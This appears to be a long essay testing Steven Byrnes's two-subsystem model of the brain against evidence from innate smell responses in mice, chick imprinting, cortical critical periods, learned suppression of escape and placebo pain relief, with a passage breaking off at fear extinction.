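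The researchers gave cells in the olfactory bulb a protein that shuts them down in response to light. They then shone light only on the ends of these cells' axons in the cortical amygdala, which left the bulb's other connections working. With this connection silenced, eleven mice spent on average 23 percent of their time near TMT, up from 9 percent. In six mice, silencing it also removed the attraction to 2-phenylethanol, a component of rose oil, and time near that odour fell from 37 to 23 percent. Both responses returned once the light was off.

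Shining light on the bulb's axons in the piriform cortex had no such effect, but Root and colleagues warn that the light may not have reached enough of this large region. The evidence for the cortical amygdala is stronger, because silencing its own cells in five other mice also greatly reduced avoidance.

The team then did the reverse. They marked the cells in the cortical amygdala that responded to an odour and later switched them on with light, with no odour present. Mice avoided the place where the light activated the TMT cells and approached the place where it activated the 2-phenylethanol cells. They were indifferent when it activated cells for a neutral odour. No one had trained the mice to respond to any of these odours.

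The cortical amygdala is usually interpreted as part of an innate circuit. If so, it doesn't learn from scratch in Byrnes's sense, because it is useful the first time a mouse smells a fox. This argument changes little if the cortical amygdala only relays a signal already sorted in the olfactory bulb, rather than working out what the smell means. A relay's inputs must still be connected to the right outputs, and here they seem to be connected correctly before training.

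### The same code, but different wiring

The activity of the cortical amygdala looks much less innate. Iurilli and Datta (2017), in *Population Coding in an Innately Relevant Olfactory Area*, recorded from its posterolateral nucleus, the part that receives ordered input from the olfactory bulb. Individual cells did not signal which odour was present or whether it was good or bad, but groups of cells did encode the odour's identity, much as they do in the piriform cortex. Datta Lab's *How are Odors Linked to Innate Behaviors?* (2017) adds that the group analysis combined cells from several animals, and that the results do not rule out dedicated connections for particular odours.

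A defender of Byrnes could take this as a sign that the cortical amygdala learns like the piriform cortex, which fits his theory very well. Choi and colleagues showed in 2011 that switching on an arbitrary group of piriform cells can make a mouse approach or avoid something. But Root and colleagues point out that this happens only after training has taught the mouse what the cells' activity predicts.

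The newest experiments count against treating the two areas alike. Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, recorded 345 cells in the posterolateral nucleus of 13 mice while presenting two attractive, two neutral and two unpleasant odours. They confirmed that the cells' activity identifies the odour but not whether it is good or bad. But stimulating the front of the nucleus made mice avoid the place where it happened, and stimulating the back made them approach.

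In one version of the experiment, the researchers marked only cells that had responded to TMT, a fox odour. Switching on the marked cells at the front made mice stay away, but switching on those at the back attracted them. The cells' effect on behaviour therefore depends on where they are and where they send their signals.

Many cells at the front project to the medial amygdala, while many at the back project to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important in reward. Howe and colleagues silenced each group in turn. Mice avoided TMT much less when the cells that project to the medial amygdala were silenced, but they were still attracted to 2-phenylethanol. Silencing the cells that project to the accumbens eliminated the attraction to 2-phenylethanol but not the avoidance of TMT.

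One explanation is that an odour activates both groups and the mouse responds to the balance between them. If aᵢ is the activity of cell i, the response might be

R = Σ sᵢaᵢ

where sᵢ is +1 for a cell that projects to the accumbens and −1 for one that projects to the medial amygdala. An odour could then have a fixed meaning even though no cell responds only to good smells or only to bad ones.

The recordings could easily have missed such a balance. At most about 10 percent of the 345 cells, or 35, responded on a typical trial. Suppose that 60 percent of the cells that respond to TMT project to the medial amygdala. A sample of 35 would contain 21 of them on average, compared with 17 or 18 if the split were even, and chance alone would often produce a difference that size. The researchers found no difference between the front and back of the nucleus, but they did not know where each recorded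 cell projected, so the idea needs a direct test. The mice also had their heads held still, and the balance may develop only in mice that are free to move.

### Could the mice have learned these responses?

Laboratory mice probably didn't learn to avoid TMT from earlier experience, because they don't live near foxes. TMT may also irritate the nose, which would send a separate signal to the brainstem through the trigeminal nerve, which carries pain from the face. But Howe and colleagues cite experiments in which removing the olfactory bulb stopped animals from freezing at the smell, while damaging the trigeminal nerve did not.

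The attraction to 2-phenylethanol is less clearly innate. Many plants and fermented foods contain it, so a mouse may have encountered it in its feed or bedding and learned to associate it with eating. How the attraction benefits a mouse is also unclear, which matters because Byrnes's definition concerns useful outputs. A stronger test would use an odour that mice clearly benefit from approaching, and mice whose food and bedding had never contained it.

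A defender of the division could say that even the response to TMT is learned, within minutes of the mouse first smelling it. Some other part of the brain would recognise the odour as dangerous and teach the cortical amygdala to respond. Researchers could test this by blocking changes in the cortical amygdala's synapses, while leaving its ordinary signals intact, and then presenting TMT for the first time. If the mouse still avoided it, the cortical amygdala would not have learned the response during the test.

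### Does the signal take another route?

Byrnes suggests that such recognition might work through the necklace glomeruli, a ring of unusual glomeruli at the back of the olfactory bulb that carry some smell signals to the brain. They would give the steering subsystem direct access to smells, as in vision, where the superior colliculus gets its own input from the eyes.

The necklace glomeruli may well carry some innate signals. Some of them respond to carbon disulphide, a chemical in other mice's breath that helps a mouse learn which foods are safe. But experiments by Root and colleagues suggest that the necklace glomeruli are not enough to make mice avoid TMT. Half of the mice had the light on the first time they were tested with an odour. If a separate route to the brainstem were enough, those mice should have avoided TMT anyway, but all eleven mice avoided it far less with the light on.

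Evidence from mice with a genetic defect supports the same conclusion. Most smell cells in the nose need a channel called Cnga2 to respond normally, but the cells that feed the necklace glomeruli use a related channel, Cnga3. *Visualization of odor-induced neuronal activity by immediate early gene expression* reports that mice without Cnga2 did not avoid TMT and investigated it more than normal mice did, although TMT still activated their olfactory bulbs. These mice have had a poor sense of smell since birth, so their brains may be abnormal in other ways. Still, their necklace route should have been working, yet it didn't produce avoidance.

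A defender could reply that this route only teaches and never triggers behaviour by itself. That is possible, but it gives up some of the theory's appeal. If birds are too dangerous for a mouse to learn about by trial and error, so are foxes, and the brainstem should be able to respond to both on its own.

### Social smells and the medial amygdala

The medial amygdala can also set off innate social behaviour. Singh and Gobrogge review experiments in which activating cells in its upper rear part with light made male mice attack. Silencing the inhibitory cells there stopped attacks altogether. But the medial amygdala may only excite the attack centre in the hypothalamus, so these experiments don't show that it generates the attack. Its own role is more likely to be recognising the other mouse.

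Some of that recognition seems to depend on how the cells develop. Cells that express the gene *Foxp2* respond specifically to males and become much more active when an attack begins. A second group, descended from embryonic cells that expressed *Dbx1*, responds to every kind of social stimulus as soon as it appears. The two groups separate in the embryo, before the mouse can have learned anything about males. Experience could still give each group its adult responses, so the best test would be to record from both groups in males that had not met another male since weaning.

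This weakens Byrnes's claim that the genome can't contain information about which cells will come to represent what. If a cell's embryonic origin predicts that it will respond to males, genes could use that origin to connect *Foxp2* cells to the attack centre, whatever the animal later experiences.

### The central amygdala before and after training

The central amygdala, where mice associate a new flavour with illness, looks more like a learning structure. Kong, Ancell and colleagues (2025), in *Valence and salience encoding in the central amygdala*, followed its cells in ten mice as they learned that one cue meant food and another meant an electric shock to the feet. On the first day of food training, 251 of 1,078 cells (23 percent) changed their activity when the mouse went to collect the food. By the tenth day, 536 of 872 (61 percent) did.

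Fewer cells responded to the cues. No cells responded to the food cue on day 1, but 112 of the 872 did on day 10. During shock training, 219 of 519 cells responded to the shock, but only 43 responded to the cue before it. The day after shock training, no more cells responded to the cues than before any training.

The team could track 303 cells through both kinds of training: 198 reacted differently to food and shock, 46 reacted the same way to both, and 59 reacted to neither. The central amygdala therefore receives separate information about good and bad events, which it would need to learn what predicts them. Its response to shock in the first session could be innate, but the signal probably comes from the brainstem, which sends it information about pain. The growing response to food suggests that its cells adapt, although some of the change may be because the mice became better at getting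 the food.

### A woman without an amygdala

Human evidence comes mainly from S.M., a woman who lost her amygdala on both sides to a rare genetic disease. The neuroscientist Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a pet shop that sold snakes and spiders and to a haunted house, and showed her horror films. She reported almost no fear and wanted to touch the snakes. But in a study published in 2013, the team had her inhale air with 35 percent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating, and she panicked. Two other women with the same kind of damage also panicked, compared with only three of twelve healthy volunteers.

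Fear of suffocation therefore doesn't require an amygdala, which counts against any theory that locates all fear there. The brainstem monitors carbon dioxide in the blood, so the result also fits Byrnes's view that the steering subsystem can produce a powerful drive on its own.

S.M.'s lack of fear of snakes is harder to interpret. Her amygdala may once have contained an innate detector for such threats, or it may have been where she would have learned about them. Her disease also destroyed all its nuclei, so her case can't show which ones matter. The role of the cortical amygdala in people is still uncertain, according to *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks*.

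### How many exceptions are too many?

Byrnes could respond to the evidence on smell by moving the nuclei involved to the steering subsystem. According to the changelog of *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he has already taken the thalamus and pallidum out of the learning subsystem, which lowered his estimate of that subsystem's share of the human brain from 96 percent to over 90. He also suggests that the olfactory bulb may be an exception, because it develops as part of the cortex but works more like the thalamus. In 2023 he titled a post "I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy".

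There are good reasons to move the medial amygdala into the steering subsystem. Some of its cells, whatever they turn out to do, share an origin with cells of the hypothalamus. The front of the posterolateral nucleus could move with it, since Howe and colleagues note that atlases based on gene activity already group the two. Together, these changes would put most of the circuit for avoiding foxes in the steering subsystem.

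The back of the same nucleus is harder to place. The atlases group it with the older parts of the cortex, and it projects to the nucleus accumbens. Byrnes puts both the older cortex and the accumbens in the learning subsystem. Mice need this projection to be attracted to 2-phenylethanol. If the attraction is learned, Byrnes can keep the projection in the learning subsystem. If it is innate, he would have to move this cortex-like tissue to the steering subsystem only because it doesn't fit his division.

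Cell variety doesn't give him an independent reason either. Chen and Macosko count the olfactory cortex among the learning centres. Howe and colleagues found 14 types of excitatory cell in and around the posterolateral nucleus, a lot for about a cubic millimetre of tissue, but most of the types blend into one another, as they do in the cortex.

How much exceptions weaken the theory depends more on how many outcomes it still rules out than on how large the exceptions are. The posterolateral nucleus has about 170,000 cells in a mouse, roughly 0.2 percent of the brain, so moving it to the other subsystem would hardly change the share of the brain that learns from scratch. But if each of 13 nuclei can belong to either subsystem, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible arrangements. A theory that predicts one arrangement and allows up to two exceptions is compatible with 92 of them, or about 1 percent.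 With up to four exceptions it is compatible with 13 percent, and with up to six, exactly half. This calculation treats every arrangement as equally likely and every nucleus as a single unit, which the posterolateral nucleus evidently isn't. Still, it shows how quickly a few more exceptions would leave the theory making only weak predictions about the amygdala.

The evidence supports Byrnes's reasoning about why a brain needs two sets of senses better than it supports his map of the brain. The mouse's smell system has almost exactly the arrangement he describes, with orderly connections to the cortical amygdala and scattered ones to the piriform cortex. His comparison with the fruit fly's lateral horn also holds up. When researchers silenced one group of cells there, untrained flies avoided 7 of 12 odours less strongly, according to *Differential Role for a Defined Lateral Horn Neuron Subset*.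 But his map puts the cortical amygdala in the learning subsystem, which he says starts out useless.

Reassigning that tissue to the steering subsystem would not be ad hoc if it led to new predictions. Root and colleagues suggest that the cortical amygdala receives innate signals directly from the olfactory bulb and learned ones through the piriform cortex. If the front of the posterolateral nucleus belongs to the steering subsystem, a mouse that learns to approach the smell of a fox for food should show changes mainly in the piriform route, with little change in the direct connections from the bulb. Silencing the piriform cortex should then make the mouse afraid of the smell again.

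## Is imprinting innate or learned?

In filial imprinting, a chick becomes attached to a conspicuous moving object soon after hatching and follows it in preference to anything else. In nature the object is nearly always the chick's mother, but in a laboratory it can be a rotating red box. The attachment can't be wholly innate, because no gene specifies a red box. It can't be wholly learned either, because chicks prefer some shapes and movements to others before they have seen any of them. The attachment matters to Byrnes's division mainly because it looks like a new goal that evolution did not choose.

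### How researchers measure an attachment

Chicks usually stay in a dark incubator until researchers train them by showing them an object. Later the chick has a choice between that object and a new one, and the researchers record how much it tries to approach each. If F is its approach towards the familiar object and N its approach towards the new one, then

preference score = 100 × F / (F + N)

A chick that approaches only the familiar object scores 100, and one with no preference scores 50. As McCabe (2026) explains in *Filial Imprinting*, the two objects should be about equally attractive to untrained chicks, or the score will partly reflect the objects' appearance.

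Chicks that spend 15 minutes with a rotating, internally lit red box or blue cylinder prefer that object for at least two days. An hour of training produces about the same preference score, but the preference is more resistant to change. When chicks spent 30 minutes with the other object the next day, the preference weakened in those trained for 15 minutes but not in those trained for an hour.

Chicks take longer to learn details. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed jungle fowl, they can tell it from another fowl with similar plumage. Ducklings can even learn a relation between objects. If they imprint on a pair of objects with the same shape, they later prefer a new matching pair to a new mismatched pair.

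### A bias towards hens and a memory of one object

The imprinting memory depends on a small region of the chick's pallium called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. Chicks that lose the IMM on both sides before training do not imprint, although McCabe reports no other effects on their behaviour. After training, more sites in the IMM respond to the familiar object, while responses to an unfamiliar one stay the same.

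In one experiment, researchers sent electrical pulses into the IMM of chicks at either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts per second for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the same rate. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect. The IMM can therefore store a pattern that makes a matching object attractive, even if the chick has never seen it.

Lesion experiments also revealed a second process, outside the IMM, that draws chicks to a stuffed jungle fowl. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes a 1984 survey by McCabe and Gabriel Horn of experiments on chicks without an IMM. The damage eliminated learned preferences for boxes and cylinders but only partly reduced the preference for the fowl.

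Researchers took the stuffed fowl apart and showed chicks the pieces in different arrangements to find out what attracted them. The head and neck mattered most, and later work narrowed this to the natural arrangement of the eyes and beak. The bias is broad enough that chicks also approach a stuffed duck or a polecat, which is a predator. It does not appear in chicks left undisturbed in the dark, but handling them or exposing them to light brings it out, mostly between 10 and 40 hours after hatching. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists other unlearned preferences, including the colour red, things that move by themselves, and moving dots that trace an animal's walk.

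On the two-process account, these biases lead the chick to something that is probably a hen, and the IMM learns which hen it is. Damage to the IMM leaves the bias intact, as does a poison that depletes noradrenaline and impairs imprinting. The evidence that the two processes are separate would be more complete if researchers could also remove the bias while leaving the chick able to imprint on a box.

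The processes also interact, since learning about one object can switch on an unlearned preference for different ones. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, trained chicks with a rotating red toy, which does not move like an animal. Such training brings out the preference for moving dots that trace a walking chick.

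Byrnes would expect the bias to come from the steering subsystem. Transplants of quail tissue into chickens show that a bias of this kind can be built into brain tissue. *When sounds come alive* reports that chicks given neural tissue from quail embryos came to prefer quail calls. *Brain switching* (Balaban, 2005) reports that tissue from the quail's midbrain gave chickens' crowing a quail-like rhythm, while tissue from the forebrain had no effect. The midbrain is part of the brainstem, so the crowing result fits Byrnes's division of the brain well, but the preference for quail calls may come from a different part of the brain.

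The visual biases are harder to assign to one subsystem. The septum and the preoptic area are more active when a chick sees a live chick than when it sees a rotating model of one. They also respond more to an object that changes speed by itself. The preoptic area is related to the hypothalamus, which fits Byrnes's division, but he puts the lateral septum in the learning subsystem. If the septum recognises self-propelled motion before any learning, it is an exception to his division, like the cortical amygdala in mice. But its activity may only reflect a signal from elsewhere in the brain.

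### A hormone opens the learning window

Chicks imprint most readily in the first three days after hatching. The start of this sensitive period depends on T3, the active form of thyroid hormone. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* explains that T3 in the brain begins to rise on the fifteenth day of incubation and peaks just before hatching. It rises again during imprinting, when more thyroid hormone enters the brain from the blood. Blocking this inflow prevents imprinting.

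T3 can also reopen the sensitive period for imprinting. Chicks between four and six days old usually can't imprint, but they can about 30 minutes after an injection of T3, even if it is injected only into the IMM, according to *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone*. The hormone makes the chick able to learn from whatever it sees next, but doesn't determine what the chick follows. McCabe notes that extra thyroid hormone can't extend the period beyond about ten days after hatching.

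Imprinting itself also helps end the sensitive period, because a chick attached to one object avoids others. This avoidance can hide the fact that the chick can still learn. If chicks spend long enough with a second object, they come to prefer it. But in experiments McCabe describes, the preference for the first object returned after three days alone, so the second attachment had not erased the first.

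### What opens and closes critical periods in the cortex

The mammalian cortex has similar windows, which neuroscientists call critical periods. The best known is in the visual cortex. If one eye stays closed during this period, the cortex permanently loses much of its response to that eye. *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction* reports that the period in mice peaks about 28 days after birth and ends at 35 to 40 days. It lasts longer in cats and primates.

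The period opens when inhibitory cells containing the protein parvalbumin mature. These cells release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal. Benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen GABA's effect, can start the period early, according to *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity*. Mice that lack an enzyme for making GABA show no shift when one eye is closed, but *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* reports that benzodiazepines restore their ability to change.

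As the period ends, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around the parvalbumin cells. *CDKL5 deficiency results in atypical subregion-specific expression of perineuronal nets* cites experiments in which removing the nets from adult animals restored the response to closing an eye. The nets therefore help keep the period from reopening.

Experience affects the timetable too. Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity* that the stress hormone corticosterone rises in mice when their eyes open, about two weeks after birth. The rise was smaller in mice that lived in darkness. The hormone makes astrocytes, a type of support cell, mature in a way that restricts further change in the cortex. So light gives the cortex something to learn and also helps end the period of easy learning.

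The learning rule that could tune cortical cells to edges also shows how such a timetable differs from what the animal learns. If the speed of learning η varies with age t, the rule becomes

Δwᵢ = η(t) · xᵢ · y

The genome can largely determine η(t) with a few numbers, such as the times when learning speeds up and slows down. The activity of the two cells, xᵢ and y, depends on what the animal sees. The animal stores an experience only if η is above zero and the input is active. A change in η isn't learning, because it contains no information about the world. It also isn't a fixed reflex, because it produces no particular behaviour.

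A change in how fast an animal learns can still have a large effect on what it ends up wanting. If a chick learned ten times as fast in its first three days as it did afterwards, it would need a month with a later object to learn as much about it as it had about the first. Because a hen is usually nearby in those three days, the genome can almost guarantee that the chick becomes attached to its mother without encoding a description of her. Byrnes's theory already allows learning speed to change on a timetable, so critical periods are no objection to it, even though the cells and nets that control them are in the cortex itself.

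### How drives choose an animal's lessons

In *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, Leopold and Averbeck (2022) describe a similar division of labour in the forebrain. They call the hypothalamus the tutor and the telencephalon the student that gradually becomes the master. The hypothalamus makes a young animal seek food, warmth and company. These behaviours keep the animal alive and give the rest of the forebrain the experiences it needs to mature.

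Suckling is one of their examples. An innate drive and an innate response to the mother's pheromones bring a newborn mammal to the teat. While it feeds, it learns her individual smell and the smells of its siblings. It can then recognise them, which shapes its later friendships, rivalries and choice of mate.

In the simplest version of this theory, the hypothalamus could tutor the telencephalon without any direct connection to it, just by making the animal do things. Leopold and Averbeck think the two interact more than this. The hypothalamus sends signals to the septum and parts of the amygdala, reaches other areas through the thalamus, and releases chemicals such as oxytocin directly into the telencephalon. It can also signal through the dopamine system that an action has met a need.

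Self-tuition adds to the idea of a reward function, because a bias in attention determines what experience is available to the learner. Suppose ten things are moving near a chick and only one is a hen. If the chick watches them all equally, a tenth of its experience will be of the hen. If the hen is nine times as attractive as each of the others, the share rises to half, and the IMM can learn more about her than about anything else without further instruction.

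The hypothalamus may start imprinting, but what a chick learns next soon depends partly on what it already knows. After 15 minutes of exposure to one colour, chicks pressed a pedal to see a new colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. McCabe suggests that a brief preference for slight novelty would lead a chick to look at its mother from several angles.

### Where is the chick's new goal?

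Imprinting may be the best example of Byrnes's model. On this reading, the steering subsystem contains a permanent drive to stay near a companion, and the IMM only identifies the companion. A red box becomes attractive because the IMM signals that it is familiar and the innate drive makes familiar things attractive.

A rival interpretation is that the learning subsystem comes to produce the attraction itself. An innate bias would start the process, but after training, the circuits that recognise the box could make the chick follow it without help from the steering subsystem. The chick would then have a lasting goal that the steering subsystem neither contains nor maintains.

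Damaging the IMM after imprinting can't distinguish between these readings, because both predict that a chick that loses its only memory of the box will stop preferring it. *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory* reports that lesions within three hours of training disrupt the preference, but that by 26 hours a second store called S′ can sustain it without the IMM. S′ needs the right side of the IMM to form. The preference therefore disappears if surgeons remove the right side soon after training and the left side a day later, but survives if they remove the left side first. Erasing an older attachment would require disabling S′ as well, and both readings again predict the same result.

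They disagree about what would happen if experimenters left both memories intact and disabled the innate drive for company. If the drive is still necessary, the chick should lose interest in the box but still recognise it, which it could show by learning to use the box as a signal for where to find heat. If the goal has moved into learned tissue, the chick should keep following the box. The experimenters would also have to check that the chick still ran towards food, because damage to the hypothalamus can affect much more than social behaviour.

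Researchers would have to disable whatever makes companions attractive to the chick, which they have not yet identified. The preoptic area is a plausible place to start. Disabling only the detector for hen-like shapes would not be enough because, even on the first reading, the chick may no longer need that detector once it has found something to follow.

Some indirect evidence favours the first reading, because early memories seem to serve more than one drive. Adult Japanese quail prefer their first cousins to the birds they grew up with, perhaps because this limits inbreeding. Domestic chickens also prefer birds slightly different from their early companions, but not if they lost the IMM shortly after hatching. The memory that keeps a chick close to its family thus seems to help the adult find a mate outside it, as would be expected if the memory records who is familiar and separate drives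 determine how the bird responds. This evidence is not conclusive, because sexual preferences also depend on later experience, and the two behaviours may not use exactly the same memory.

Byrnes's claim that all desires come directly or indirectly from innate drives could be true under either result. But the steering subsystem would keep more control if the attachment still depends on the drive for company, because changing that drive would then change the attachment at any age. If the attachment has become independent of the drive, the same change would affect it in a newly hatched chick but not a few days later.

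The location of S′, which McCabe says is still unknown, could cause a different problem for Byrnes. If S′ is in the hypothalamus or brainstem, the steering subsystem can hold a lasting record of an object as arbitrary as a red box. The problem doesn't arise if S′ is elsewhere in the pallium, because the chick has then stored its memory in two learning structures.

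## Can the cortex overrule innate reactions?

An inert cream can make a burn hurt less if the patient believes it is a painkiller. People also learn to ignore false alarms, and some go without food for weeks on principle. If beliefs can override pain, fear or hunger, the steering subsystem does not seem to have final control over these reactions. Byrnes's claim that every human goal comes from innate drives would then mean little, because the cortex could cancel any drive it had learned to disregard.

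Byrnes replies that learned beliefs act through innate circuits. In his model, the cortex proposes a plan, and other learned circuits predict how the body will react to it. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with their own information about the body and send a reward that strengthens the plan or makes the brain drop it. *Intro to brain like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation* compares this to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of a program chooses actions and another estimates how well those actions will turn out.

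A learned expectation can therefore change an innate reaction, but only as far as the innate circuit allows. Suppose that g is what the brainstem's own senses report, p is the learned prediction, and a is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the circuit gives to its own senses. A simple version would be

reaction = a · g + (1 − a) · p

If a burn registers as 10 and the person expects 4, the reaction is 7 when a is 0.5 and 9.4 when a is 0.9. The cortex can learn any value of p, but the genome supplies the rule that sets a.

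Sometimes a person acts against an innate reaction even though it stays strong. Byrnes explains that another drive outweighs it. In one of his examples, someone who feels sick still orders a cake in time for next week's party. Nausea counts against any plan that involves eating, but the thought of regretting a missed deadline counts in favour of ordering the cake.

### Mice that learn to ignore a shadow

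Mice innately flee from a dark shape expanding overhead. This escape depends on the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a region deep in the midbrain, and works without the forebrain. Mice can learn that the shape is harmless, but for several days those with a shelter often still run to it when the shape appears.

Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, made the learning faster by putting a barrier between the mouse and its shelter. They showed the mouse the shape repeatedly, faintly at first and then with more contrast. Then they removed the barrier and showed the shape at full contrast six to ten times. The trained mice rarely fled.

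The researchers used light to silence several higher visual areas of the cortex. In untrained mice, this had no effect on escape. Mice that had these areas silenced during training still fled from the shape afterwards. When the researchers silenced the areas only after training, the mice kept ignoring the shape, so these areas were necessary for learning to ignore it but not for remembering to.

The memory seems to be in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a group of mostly inhibitory cells next to the thalamus. The vLGN receives signals from the eyes and can block escape by inhibiting the superior colliculus. Silencing the vLGN after training made the mice flee again, and they stopped fleeing as soon as the silencing ended. This result alone doesn't show where the memory is, because a mouse without a working vLGN might be more easily frightened in general.

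Better evidence comes from the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas. Switching on these cells stopped untrained mice from fleeing, and destroying them before training impaired learning. Destroying the more numerous cells that receive input from the primary visual cortex made no difference. As the mice learned, the first group of cells responded more strongly to the shape, and the increase remained when the researchers silenced the input from the cortex.

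Before training, other inhibitory cells hold these vLGN cells back. Learning weakens that inhibition through endocannabinoids, cannabis-like chemicals that the brain makes itself. If s is the input from the eyes, c the input from the cortex and h the inhibition, the response of a vLGN cell is roughly

v = s + c − h

With invented values of s = 4, c = 1 and h = 4, the response before training is 1. If training reduces h to 1, the response rises to 4, and would still be 3 without the cortex. Blocking endocannabinoids in the vLGN prevented learning but did not affect escape in untrained mice. A drug that acts like endocannabinoids produced a long-lasting suppression of fleeing in mice without training.

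The result partly conflicts with Byrnes's model. In that model, the steering subsystem trains the cortex, but here the cortex helps to train a structure below it. Mederos and colleagues think this challenges the traditional view that flexible behaviour depends mainly on changes in the cortex and other parts of the telencephalon. The vLGN is outside the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it fits better in the steering subsystem than in the learning subsystem because it controls an innate escape response.

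However, the vLGN may store only a single setting for how strongly to hold back escape. That would explain the results, and Byrnes already allows the steering subsystem to have such settings. The case against him would be stronger if mice could learn to ignore an expanding disc while still fleeing from an expanding triangle, and could still tell them apart with the visual cortex silenced, because the vLGN would then hold information about particular shapes.

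It is also unclear what the cortex contributes to the learning. Mederos and colleagues describe it as instructing the vLGN, but their experiments show only that its activity is necessary during learning. The signal might carry the information that the shape is harmless, or it might only provide the extra excitation that vLGN cells need in order to change. Researchers could test this by stimulating the fibres from the cortex in an irregular, artificial pattern each time the shape appeared. If the mice still learned to ignore the shape, the signal would not need to carry much information.

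Either way, this case fits Byrnes's reply fairly well. The cortex changes an innate reaction through an existing pathway for controlling it, and circuits below the cortex still determine whether the mouse runs.

### How the expectation of relief reduces pain

The standard explanation of placebo pain relief also involves the PAG. Researchers first reported in the late 1960s that electrically stimulating this region greatly reduces pain. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* (Henderson, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the pathway from the PAG through the lower brainstem to the spinal cord, where it weakens incoming pain signals. The ventrolateral part of the PAG does this with the help of opioids, morphine-like chemicals that the body produces, while the lateral part can relieve pain without them.

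The pathway can work without the cortex, and it is useful because pain would distract an animal that needs to flee or hide. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes also lists lower sensitivity to pain as an innate effect of hunger. A placebo might therefore work by activating a system that evolved for other purposes.

Experiments on rodents support the idea that the cortex can overrule innate reactions. Neyama, Wu and colleagues gave rats with nerve injuries one painkilling injection a day for four days (*Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia*, 2025). On the fifth day, an injection of salt water also made the rats less sensitive to pain. This relief largely disappeared when the researchers suppressed the cells that connect the prefrontal cortex to the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray (PAG).

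UC San Diego's *Neurobiologists Hack Brain Circuits Tied to Placebo Pain Relief* describes a study in which researchers gave mice a form of the drug naloxone that blocks opioid receptors only where they shine light. They found that placebo relief, like relief from morphine, depends on opioid signals in the ventrolateral PAG. *Convergent state-control of endogenous opioid analgesia* reports that opioid-releasing cells there also relieve pain while an animal recovers from injury and when it has learned to expect a threat. The placebo effect thus seems to share its final steps with other kinds of natural pain relief.

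*Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief* (Chen, Niehaus and colleagues, 2024) describes another route, which runs from the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, to the pons and cerebellum. The researchers trained mice for three days in two connected chambers, the first with a painfully hot floor (48 °C) and the second with a comfortable one (30 °C). On the test day, both floors were at 48 °C. Trained mice that crossed into the second chamber took longer than untrained mice to lick their paws, rear up or jump.

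The cingulate cells that project to the pons became more active as the trained mice crossed. Silencing their connections in the pons removed much of the relief, and activating those connections made untrained mice slower to pull their paws away from a hot surface. The pons sends signals on to the cerebellum, where some Purkinje cells also became more active at the crossing. But the researchers only recorded from these cells, so it is not certain that the relief depends on them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum may act on the PAG, which would connect the new route with the older account, but nobody has tested this.

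The relief lasted only about 45 seconds, and mice shut in the second chamber got none. Byrnes's reply would predict this if innate circuits accept a learned expectation briefly and then give more weight to the evidence from the paws. The cortex could also have revised the expectation, since the cingulate cells became less active after the mice arrived.

Placebo relief in people is harder to explain this way. Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024), in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, gave 392 people the same cream on two patches of skin and told them that on one patch it was a painkiller. During training, the researchers secretly applied less heat to that patch. Later, with equal heat on both, average pain ratings were 0.129 on the "painkiller" patch and 0.183 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The placebo therefore reduced pain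 ratings by about 30 percent but did not eliminate the pain.

In brain scans, the placebo did not change a pattern of activity that closely follows the strength of a painful stimulus. The statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect by 23 to 1. The placebo did change activity in regions involved in motivation and value. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, which covers 603 people, found widespread but small reductions in pain-related activity.

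If the PAG had blocked most of the pain signal in the spinal cord, the scans should have shown less of it reaching the brain. Expectation may therefore act mainly on how bad the pain seems. Byrnes can accept this if the change takes place in the innate circuits that make pain unpleasant. But if only the cortex's judgement of the pain changes, his explanation fails, because innate circuits did not produce the relief. In that case, the drive to avoid pain might still be as strong as before.

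A learning experiment could help distinguish these possibilities. People would see one symbol before heat on the placebo-treated patch of skin and another before equal heat on the untreated patch, then choose which symbol to avoid. If the placebo weakened their avoidance as well as their pain ratings, it probably reduced the training signal that pain normally provides. If it lowered only the ratings, the innate drive probably stayed intact.

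Expecting pain relief does not always produce it. In *Direct comparisons of neural activity during placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia*, only 22 of 46 people felt less pain with a fake painkiller, though the others had expected just as much relief. Innate circuits may have overridden the prediction in those who felt no relief. But defenders of the two-subsystem view need evidence of this besides the missing relief, or they could use the same explanation for any placebo that failed.

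### Why extinguished fear comes back

If a rat repeatedly hears a tone just before an electric shock, it learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then keeps coming without the shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction. The memory that the tone is dangerous survives, but according to *How Fear Memory is Updated*, the rat also forms a new memory that the tone is safe, and the two compete.

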